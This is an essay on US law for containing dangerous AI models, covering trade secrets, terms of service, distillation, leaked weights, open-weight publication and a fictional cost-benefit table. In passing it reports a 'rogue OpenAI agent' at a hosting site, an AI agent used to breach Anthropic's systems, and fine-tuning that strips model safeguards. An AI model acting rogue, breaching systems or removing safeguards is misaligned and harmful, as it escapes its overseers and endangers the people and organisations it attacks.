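# Private property rights and public-law controls as means of containing dangerous AI capabilities

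## How AI capabilities spread, and two kinds of law that could stop them

Some AI models can do things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as finding exploitable flaws in widely used software. Containment means keeping such a capability from people or states that do not yet have it. The law can do this in two ways. It can give the company that made the model an exclusive right, which is a private right to stop others from taking, using or copying something. Or it can impose a public-law control, which is a duty owed to the state, such as a duty not to export the model, publish it, or hold it without permission. Most of the relevant law is US law, and the live disputes of 2025 and 2026 are in the United States.

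### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the result of a very resource-intensive process. Once training ends, however, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the legal trouble arises because training is expensive while copying the file costs almost nothing.

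With a closed model the developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. Customers send requests and get answers back. The developer can turn customers away, watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards overnight or switch the whole thing off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. (This is less than "open source" in the traditional sense, since the developer often keeps back the training data and much of the code. For containment the weights matter most, because they are what a stranger needs to run the model and change it.)

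Nobody can recall published weights. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Anyone who downloads the file can copy it and pass it on indefinitely. Each copy runs on its holder's own machines, so the developer can't see it, update it or turn it off. The holder can also remove the model's safeguards against dangerous requests at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Developers attach private licence terms to their downloads, but Özcan and colleagues point to the allegation that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes even though the terms expressly prohibited it.

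*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes a dispute over whether to limit the spread of models at all. Some people expect openness to bring innovation, wide access and independent scrutiny, while others fear catastrophic misuse and harm to national security. News reports in 2026 gave both sides evidence. CBS News covered the concerns in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reported that an open-weight Chinese model helped a model-hosting site contain a rogue OpenAI agent while Washington was considering a ban on open-weight AI.

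### Five routes out

Theft is the most obvious route, though confirmed thefts of a leading model's weights are hard to find. In the closest recent case, researchers at a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into the internal systems of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, in under twelve hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said that it had detected some of the activity on its own, that it had shut off the access the same day, and that nobody had touched the weights. Cathedral reported what it found, but a foreign intelligence service would have kept the access secret and continued searching.

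Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It copies some of the other model's ability without copying its weights, so it needs no break-in. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms that it says drew billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models over millions of requests. One of them, Moonshot AI, took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its own Kimi-K3. The firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams, and they used grey-market intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get round the American companies' geographic restrictions. Each request looks much like ordinary use, and a company can't earn money from a closed model without letting customers query it.

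Capabilities can also spread through people to whom the owner gives access. In February 2023 Meta released a model called LLaMA to researchers, whose access it said it would approve case by case. The next month, as CyberScoop reported, a link to the model's weights appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies soon circulated through file-sharing networks. In June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta about the model's "unrestrained availability".

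In 2026, unauthorized users also gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had limited to about 40 companies because it considered the model too good at finding software flaws for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practices to guess where the model was. A security executive interviewed for the article was not surprised, because giving 40 large companies access probably meant giving it to thousands of people. But the forum users had access only to the service, so Anthropic could still lock them out,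 which Meta could not do to anyone who had the LLaMA file.

The simplest route is publication by the owner. OpenAI, for years one of the best-known defenders of closed models, released an open-weight model called gpt-oss in August 2025. Owners often have good commercial reasons to publish.

Finally, another developer can build the same capability independently. Anthropic and OpenAI, rivals that train their models separately, had both reached roughly the same worrying level of capability by June 2026. The Trump administration was by then overseeing releases of both companies' most advanced models, out of concern about military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere, according to *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026). R1, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a less clear example than it seemed in early 2025, because NSA, CISA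 and FBI now say that DeepSeek trained it partly on the answers of American models. (The details of their account may be unreliable, since their list of the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and its sister model V3 includes GPT-5, which came out months after R1.) Other developers follow quickly. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, though distillation may account for some of that speed.

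The legal difference between these cases lies in the owner's position. A thief, a distiller and a leaking researcher all act against the owner's wishes, so the owner would want a right to stop them. An owner who publishes has no one to stop, and a rival who builds the same capability from scratch has taken nothing from the owner.

### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability rules

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) separate two questions the law must answer when interests conflict: whose interest prevails, and how to protect it. They call the prevailing interest an entitlement and distinguish three kinds of rule for protecting it.

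- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder in a voluntary deal. The state decides who holds it but leaves the price to the parties, so the holder has a veto.
- Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a value that some organ of the state sets. The holder's complaint that he would have asked for more doesn't help him.
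- Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids the transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller, in some or all circumstances.

All three rules can apply to the same thing. In the article's running example, a man called Taney owns a house. A neighbour who wants it must meet Taney's price (a property rule). The government can take it for a public purpose if it pays what the house is objectively worth (a liability rule). If Taney is drunk, he cannot validly sell it (inalienability).

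Model weights can also fall under all three rules. A property rule protects a developer who can refuse access to anyone. If a court lets a copier carry on and only orders payment, it is applying a liability rule, which is a poor means of containment because payment does not bring the copy back. A law that forbids the developer itself to sell or publish the weights is an inalienability rule, or close to one. The fit is imperfect because Calabresi and Melamed had sales in mind, while publishing weights is more like a gift to everyone, and some public-law controls forbid even possession. The category also includes preconditions for a valid sale, such as a government licence, which allows a sale or export that the law otherwise forbids if an official agrees to it.

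An exclusive right protects the owner's choice about who gets the model, while a public-law control takes a choice away from the owner.

Both kinds of law affected Anthropic's control of its models within a few months. In April 2026, the company restricted Mythos. In June, it released Fable 5, a version with guardrails against use for cybersecurity purposes, to the general public. Days later, the administration ordered Anthropic to confine both models to US citizens, and the company withdrew them from everyone, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic owned the same weights throughout. Its property rights allowed it to restrict one model and release the other, but gave it no power to waive the order.

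A state may overrule a willing owner when a sale would harm other people who cannot bargain to prevent it. Calabresi and Melamed imagine that Taney wants to sell his land to Chase, a polluter. The sale suits both of them but lowers the value of Marshall's land next door. Marshall could pay Taney not to sell, but many landowners are in Marshall's position. Each hopes that the others will pay, and finding out who stands to lose costs money, so the bargain never happens. The state could use a liability rule, taxing sales to polluters by the estimated harm. If the tax would be so high that no buyer would pay it, a ban is cheaper because the state does not have to estimate the harm.

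The same reasoning can be applied to the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers. The developer is willing to publish them and the public is willing to download them. The hospitals and banks that will face the attacks are in Marshall's position, but worse off, because they do not yet know they will be targets. This is a respectable economic argument for a public-law control, but it depends on avoiding the harm being clearly cheaper than living with it. That is true of the pollution in the ban on selling to Chase, but it is disputed for open-weight models in general. The argument is stronger for one model with a demonstrated dangerous ability than for a whole class of models. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that a ban on a transaction always enriches someone, and that the enrichment may be the real motive. A ban on open-weight models would benefit companies that sell access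 to closed ones.

### Why the two are easy to confuse

A company that makes its money from a closed model guards the weights, screens its customers and pursues people who copy it. A state that wanted to stop the model from proliferating would ask for much the same, and the effect can look the same from abroad. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that China publicly champions open AI but privately fears Mythos, an American model it cannot access. The restriction on access began as a private company's decision about its own product.

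Private property rights work like public controls only as long as the owner has an interest in secrecy, and owners change their minds. OpenAI's chief executive said in January 2025 that its closed approach may have put it on the wrong side of history, and the company released the open-weight gpt-oss models that summer. Meta's chief executive championed open models in 2024, but a year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Both companies were within their rights. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but it does not oblige the holder to keep it secret.

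Governments also mix the two kinds of law. In their advisory on distillation, the US agencies describe a threat to national technological leadership, but much of the wrongdoing they list consists of breaches of the American companies' terms of use, which are private contracts. They also direct their three immediate recommendations to the companies, advising them to detect suspicious accounts, subtly degrade the answers those accounts get, and share intelligence with one another. Because this is only advice, a company that kept the accounts for their subscription revenue would not be breaking a law by that alone.

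### Five questions for any legal tool

Because the labels mislead, it is safer to ask the same things of every rule that might contain a model.

1. Who decides whether the capability may move: the owner, a court or an official?
2. Which acts does the rule cover? Taking, copying, using, exporting, publishing and merely holding a model are different acts, and a rule against one may leave the others free.
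3. Who can waive it?
4. Whom does it bind? A contract generally binds the people who agreed to it, which is little help against a stranger who finds the file on a message board.
5. What happens on breach? For weights the timing matters as much as the severity, since a penalty that arrives after the file has spread can only deter the next person.

The two restrictions on Mythos show how far the answers can diverge for a single model.

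| | Anthropic's own limit, April 2026 | The government's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic | The US government |
| Acts covered | Use of Mythos by anyone outside about 40 chosen companies | Access to Mythos or Fable 5 by anyone who is not a US citizen, Anthropic's own staff included |
| Who can waive it | Anthropic, whenever it likes | The government, which later in June cleared Mythos for more than 100 US organisations |
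| Whom it binds | Companies and contractors that agreed to Anthropic's terms | Anthropic |
| On breach | Anthropic may cut off access or sue | The state may impose penalties |

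## What an owner can stop others from doing with a model

US law has no single right that covers an AI model, so lawyers have to find a right for each part. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, lists copyright for code that people wrote, patents for some methods, and trade-secret law for the weights. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it relied on secrecy, contracts and control of its own servers, which together protect less than the word "owner" suggests.

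### Copyright and patents

Copyright would be an owner's best right against strangers, because it binds people who never agreed to anything, and a copier infringes even if he didn't know the work belonged to someone. Websites that host users' files must also remove infringing ones when notified to keep their statutory protection from damages.

US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler tried to register an artwork that named an AI system, his "Creativity Machine", as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Chauvet and Fisher, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2026). An automatic training process produces a model's weights, so Chambers thinks they are unlikely to be copyrightable, though no US court has directly decided the question.

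Developers do have an argument left. Thaler also claimed to be the author himself, because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late and the judges did not consider it, according to the summary in Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The opinion even describes the necessary human as the person who "created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", in a passage that appears in National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Engineers who chose the data and designed the training run might fit that description. The difficulty, which Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* points out, is that no programmer controls which numbers come out. And *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) adds that even with a human author,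 weights are probably functional, and copyright does not cover function. (The European Union has a separate database right that rewards investment instead of authorship, and Wolters Kluwer asks whether weights might qualify. The United States has no equivalent.)

A patent is the only private right that would stop a rival who developed the same thing independently. But a model's weights are just numbers, which don't fall into any category of patentable things. A developer can sometimes patent a training method if it improves how the computer or model itself works, but must in exchange publish enough for a skilled reader to reproduce the invention. This disclosure works against containment.

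### A trade-secret claim, step by step

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). An owner who sues under it must establish three things before a court will order anything.

**There is a secret.** The information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The litigation firm Beck Reed Riden, in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, considers that the weights of a leading model easily pass this test. Someone who steals the weights avoids training costs that Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Training data, failed experiments and even the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability can also qualify, according to Hattingh (2025) in *New AI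 Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. Nobody registers a trade secret, so an owner often learns only in court whether it had one.

**The owner took reasonable measures to protect it.** What is reasonable depends on the circumstances. For an AI company, Chambers expects a mix of tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, staff training and confidentiality agreements.

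**Someone misappropriated it.** The Act covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, but not merely possessing it. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if the person knew, or had reason to know, that it came by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Disclosing or using it without consent is wrongful if the person used improper means to get it, or had reason to know at the time that it came through someone who did or who had a duty to keep it secret.

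A court can then forbid further use or disclosure, though it cannot bar an engineer from a new job merely because of what she knows. It can award the owner's losses plus the copier's gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, it can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. In exceptional cases where an injunction would be unfair, the court may apply a liability rule and let the copier continue the use in return for paying a royalty.

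The strongest remedy is a seizure order, which a judge may issue without hearing the other side. Federal officers then take the property needed to stop the secret from spreading. The owner must show, among other things, that the other party would evade an ordinary injunction, took the secret by improper means or conspired to do so, has the secret, and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The court keeps any seized drive off the internet and normally holds a hearing within seven days.

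The Act expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from improper means, so a second laboratory that independently trains a model with the same dangerous ability is not liable to the first. Reverse engineering used to be slow and to need experts, which limited how often the exception was used. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, argue that the law relied on that difficulty to separate legitimate study from copying, and that generative AI is removing it. This could make owners' secrets easier to extract lawfully and also end their trade secret protection, because information that anyone can extract in an afternoon starts to look readily ascertainable, and readily ascertainable information is not a trade secret. Weights on a company's own server are less exposed than software that customers install, because customers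 never hold the file.

The owner also cannot punish an employee for revealing a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But building a dangerous model may not violate any law, and Toner observes that existing whistleblower protections mostly don't cover such cases.

### One leaked file, on day 1 and on day 30

Suppose an engineer copies a closed model's weights onto a drive at work, takes the drive home and posts the file on a public website.

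On day 1 the owner can use every remedy in the Act against the engineer. A seizure order would have been most useful the night before, when the only stolen copy was on the drive. The owner can also sue anyone who took the file knowing what it was, such as a competitor that recognised it.

Many websites will take down a stolen file when asked, but the owner may have no way to force the others to do so under the DTSA. Even after a letter from the owner gives a site reason to know that it is distributing a stolen secret, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields it from most civil claims over what its users post. Section 230 makes an exception for claims under intellectual-property law, but Congress provided that the relevant part of the DTSA does not count as intellectual-property law for the purposes of other statutes. A copyright notice would work better if the owner had a copyright.

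A student who finds the file under an invented name and assumes it is an ordinary open-weight model may download, run and fine-tune it, because she has no reason to suspect that it was stolen. If she reads about the theft on day 3 and the weights are still secret, using the file or passing it on after that is misappropriation. She does not automatically have to delete her copy, but a court that thought she was about to use it could order her to take steps to protect the secret. The owner would have to find her before seeking any order, and it can't get a seizure order because she neither used improper means nor conspired with anyone who did.

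By day 30, thousands of people have the file and hobbyists are publishing improved versions. The weights are now generally known to people who could profit from them, so they are no longer a trade secret. Someone who downloads them on day 30, even knowing the whole story, takes nothing the Act protects, and the student can go back to using her copy. The owner can still sue the engineer and others who misappropriated the file while it was secret, but an engineer is unlikely to have the money to pay damages.

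Thirty days is only an illustration. The statute sets no number of downloads at which a secret dies. A famous model's weights might lose protection within hours, while an obscure link that the owner has removed quickly may do no legal harm. (Whether a court may order people who did not steal a secret to stop publishing it is partly a free-speech question.)

### Terms of service

A developer can use a contract to forbid things that trade-secret law allows. All the major developers of language models now treat distillation by competitors as a breach of their terms, according to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), an economic study from the Georgia Institute of Technology. But the student in the example never agreed to any terms, and neither did the thousands of people who downloaded the file after her.

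Ordinary software companies can back their licence conditions with copyright, so a customer who breaks certain conditions infringes copyright as well as breaching a contract. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argues that AI companies probably lack this support, because neither a model's weights nor its outputs are clearly copyrightable. If so, they can enforce their terms only as contracts. Courts usually remedy a breach of contract by awarding money for the developer's losses, and order the customer to do or stop doing something only when money would be inadequate. If a customer used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital's losses would not normally count towards the developer's contract claim.

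The developer's quickest remedy is to close the account, which needs no court but works only against customers it can identify. The Georgia Tech study shows in theory that if a developer can detect distillation reliably, some finite penalty will deter it completely, whatever price the developer charges for its model. Reliable detection is a strong assumption, given how the Chinese firms disguised their requests. Contract law is also poorly suited to imposing penalties, since courts generally award compensation and refuse to enforce clauses designed to punish.

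### Whether distillation is misappropriation

Trade-secret law might give owners more protection against distillation than contract does, but Beck Reed Riden found no published decision that directly addresses the question. The distiller's obvious defence is reverse engineering. It would argue that it paid for a product anyone could buy, studied how the product behaved and built a competitor.

The best precedent for the developer is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a quote, and no single quote was a secret, but the court held that taking so much of the underlying database by machine could amount to improper means, because no human could have collected that much by hand. Distillers also query at a scale beyond any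 human customer, and Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily extend the reasoning to them.

The analogy is imperfect because a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. Compulife's quotes came from the secret database, so enough of them would reproduce a large part of it, but Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. The developer would therefore have to identify which secret the distiller took. This could be the developer's accumulated learning, which it chose to expose only through a controlled service. Toner also mentions a narrower possibility, that a distiller might recreate a competitor's secret training data.

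The terms of service could help the developer here, but only to a limited extent, because customers who promise not to train a rival model haven't promised to keep the answers secret, and they publish answers all the time. It is an open question whether breaking such a promise counts as improper means. The use of false identities is better evidence for the developer, since the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means.

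Distillation is also hard to prove. Elon Musk testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and said that it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. A defendant could say that it only used the developer's model for validation. Distillation and validation both involve sending many structured questions and saving the answers, so the developer would need to see the defendant's training records to tell them apart. It is also unclear when someone who later builds on a distilled model that its makers have published has "reason to know" where the model's abilities came from.

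Under current law, distilling a model through legitimate accounts looks more like a breach of contract than theft. If the accounts are fraudulent, the owner has a plausible trade-secret claim, though nobody has yet won such a case.

### Prosecution for stealing a private secret

The state can also prosecute under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison. The thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years and requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Both crimes include knowingly possessing a stolen secret, which goes further than the civil law. But an engineer who posted weights for free, out of conviction, could argue that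 he did not intend anyone to benefit economically.

Linwei Ding was the first person convicted under the Act on AI-related charges, according to Toner. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and that while still at Google he became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. The reports of the case do not mention model weights.

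Ding's lawyers argued at his January 2026 trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, requires that the information be "actually secret" and that the owner have taken reasonable measures to keep it so. If Google had published the designs, copying them would not have been a crime under the Economic Espionage Act, however useful they were to a foreign power.

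The jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before trial that prosecutors could prove espionage without showing that a foreign government sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported, but they still had to prove whom Ding meant to benefit. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted him on the espionage counts, finding that the evidence suggested only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

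The theft convictions, each carrying a maximum of ten years in prison, stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The US government has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

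One judge's sentence in one case is weak evidence of how a thief of model weights would be punished. The delay matters more, since the sentence came more than four years after the first uploads. Punishment that late may deter other engineers, but it would do nothing to contain a file already in circulation.

### Security and speed

Private rights still give companies a reason to protect their models. Under the reasonable-measures test, a company that is careless with its weights may lose a lawsuit over their theft, so its lawyers have a reason to support its security staff. The incentive is limited because the test is based on what is reasonable for a business protecting something valuable, and doesn't clearly take into account the danger to everyone else. Toner cites a 2024 analysis by the research organisation RAND that found many areas where leading AI companies could improve their security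 immediately, so the law was not doing enough for security at that point.

Speed is the better argument for private control. The owner has the access logs and can close an account without a warrant or a new regulation. Anthropic cut off the Cathedral researchers on the day it found them, whereas a regulator would probably have learned of the intrusion from Anthropic.

The five questions give these answers for the three main tools:

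| | Trade-secret claim | Terms of service | Economic Espionage Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The owner chooses whether to sue, and a court rules | The developer, or a court if it sues | Federal prosecutors and a criminal court |
| Acts covered | Wrongful acquisition, disclosure and use | Whatever the terms forbid, including distillation | Theft, copying, passing on and knowing possession |
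| Who can waive it | The owner | The developer | Prosecutors can drop a case, and an owner who publishes first leaves them without one |
| Whom it binds | Anyone who knows or should know of the wrong, while the secret lasts | Customers who agreed | Anyone with the required intent, while the secret lasts |
| On breach | Injunction, damages and, rarely, seizure | Loss of access, and usually money | Prison, fines and forfeiture |

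## The owner's freedom to publish the weights

An owner who posts its own weights on a public website has misappropriated nothing, and afterwards it has no secret left to defend. Export law mostly leaves published technology alone, and the federal review of new models exempts American open-weight ones, so a US company that wants to publish usually can. This freedom is the basis of an argument against relying on private rights for containment:

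1. A right to exclude others includes the freedom not to exclude them.
2. Owners decide whether to publish by looking at their own gain.
3. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, most of the harm falls on other people.
4. Nobody can undo publication.
5. So stronger exclusive rights for owners do not secure containment.

The conclusion follows, but it does not rule out that owners will keep most dangerous models closed, or that publishing is the right choice for most models.

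The owner of a model's weights is free not to exclude others from them. It can bargain this freedom away, for instance by promising an investor to keep the weights secret, but the investor can release it from the promise. A developer with no duty to keep its weights secret can still be liable for what happens after it publishes them, just as a landowner who may let anyone onto his field still has to pay if he floods his neighbour's.

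The risk that someone publishes a dangerous model grows with the number of owners. Trade-secret law permits independent development, so several companies may own separate models with the same dangerous ability. If ten companies decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its model closed, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model after minimal evaluation, even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release.

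### What owners have decided

The argument's premise about private gain need only mean that owners give other people's losses less than full weight. Their recent decisions are mixed evidence on whether they do.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that owners do care about outsiders. In April 2026 the company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and such abilities would soon spread to people less careful with them. The company wanted defenders to fix the flaws first. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic said it decided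 against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. It also committed up to $100 million in free usage, which suggests that revenue was not its only concern.

Still, Anthropic alone chose when to relax the limit. It later invited about 150 more organisations, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported. Two months after the original announcement, it released the safeguarded Fable 5 to the general public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Each step may have been sensible, but property law did not require the company to get anyone else's agreement.

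Meta has changed course several times on open models. It championed them in 2024, turned cautious in 2025, and launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta would open some models again, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says can run at home on two desktop computers, but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

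Zuckerberg's stated reason for openness was that safety should not depend on an extreme concentration of power (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta also wanted to set itself apart, after its recent models had fallen short of its rivals', and to gain a political argument for support. All of these reasons may be true, but Meta had the same rights over its weights in April as in October, so those rights can't explain why it closed one model and opened the other.

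OpenAI published gpt-oss about six months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, questioned the company's closed approach.

Chinese developers publish the most model weights. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one until Meta's October release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that these models win customers largely on price. Any company with servers can offer a published model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A developer that accepts this gives up much of the income from running its own model, so presumably it values wide adoption more. American owners cannot use their own exclusive rights to stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights, unless the developer took something from them.

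### An illustration with fictional figures

Publishing the weights can harm outsiders, but it also benefits many of them. Suppose three companies each own one model and must choose between closed and open release. The figures below are fictional and in millions of dollars. The rows on outsiders include only what open release adds over closed release. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 2% chance that the hacking model causes $20 billion of damage counts as $400 million.

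| | Hacking model | Medical model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's gain from closed release | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Owner's gain from open release | 150 | 40 | 130 |
| Expected harm to outsiders if open | 400 | 20 | 100 |
| Benefit to outsiders if open | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Total for everyone if closed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total for everyone if open | −50 | 320 | 330 |
| Owner's choice | Open | Closed | Open |
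| Better for everyone together | Closed | Open | Open |

An owner who considers only its own gain compares the top two rows. The owner of the hacking model publishes for an extra $50 million and leaves everyone together $150 million worse off. The argument against owner discretion is based on this kind of case. The owner of the medical model makes the opposite mistake by keeping the model closed to protect its own $60 million. The total loss is $220 million, and the public goes without a tool that hospitals could have run on their own computers. The owner of the coding model makes the right choice for everyone, but only because that choice also happens to be the most profitable for the owner.

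Stronger exclusive rights mainly affect the top row. If better protection against distillation raised the gain from keeping the hacking model closed from $100 million to $160 million, its owner would keep it closed. The same law would make the medical model's owner even less likely to publish, because it would reward secrecy whether or not the model was dangerous. But Manhattan Institute reports that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, so a laboratory that could reliably sue distillers might publish more.

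### How much time secrecy buys

Nobody can recall published weights, but the harm a release causes also depends on what would have happened without it. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in five months, publishing today brings the harm forward by five months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured this delay for hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. (For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier figure of four to eight months, from external data.)

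The testers looked for closed models that performed about as well as each open one, then compared release dates. They gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest typically required more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, in February.

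The seven-month figure comes from tests of longer attacks on simulated networks. One of these networks imitates a company with about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse, but a full-length run cost only about $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for Opus.

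AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no human defenders. The testers probably underestimated the open models slightly, because they made no special effort to get the best out of them. A larger uncertainty is when open models will match the unusually big jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which the estimate does not predict. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

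The answer in the illustration can change if a rival will soon publish an equivalent model. Suppose the harm and benefit from the hacking model would spread evenly over 24 months, after which defenders have fixed the flaws. If the rival will publish in five months anyway, publishing today adds only five twenty-fourths of each, or about $83 million of harm and $42 million of benefit. With the owner's extra $50 million, publication now produces a net gain of about $8 million.

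That calculation understates the harm from publishing. The harm is unlikely to be spread evenly over time, since attackers do best in the first months, before defenders have patched their systems. If every owner publishes because the next one soon will, the delay also shrinks, and defenders lose the preparation time that AISI says it gives them.

### Licences and safeguards after download

Developers can attach conditions to the weights they publish. Some use standard software licences such as Apache 2.0, which Meta chose for a small model called Glimmer. Özcan and colleagues note that such licences deal mainly with copyright and redistribution and don't restrict particular uses. Developers can also write their own licences. Muse Spark Open comes with limited commercial terms that let many developers use it for free, and Meta's earlier licence forbade military use.

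A use restriction works best against a company that is easy to identify and has something to lose. Its lawyers will read the licence, and the developer can sue if the company breaches it. Cloud companies that offer the model as a paid service are also easy to find, and they have a reason to comply because they want early access to the developer's next model.

A licence restriction does little against most other people. The developer discovers a breach on someone else's machine only by luck, and a person who got the file from a friend may never have agreed to the licence. Once the weights are public, copyright and trade-secret law are unlikely to give the developer a claim against that person either. Even if the developer wins in court, it cannot recover copies it doesn't know about.

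In any case, the developer may not want to enforce its terms. Kitson reports that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and sees foreign adoption of its core principles as a good outcome.

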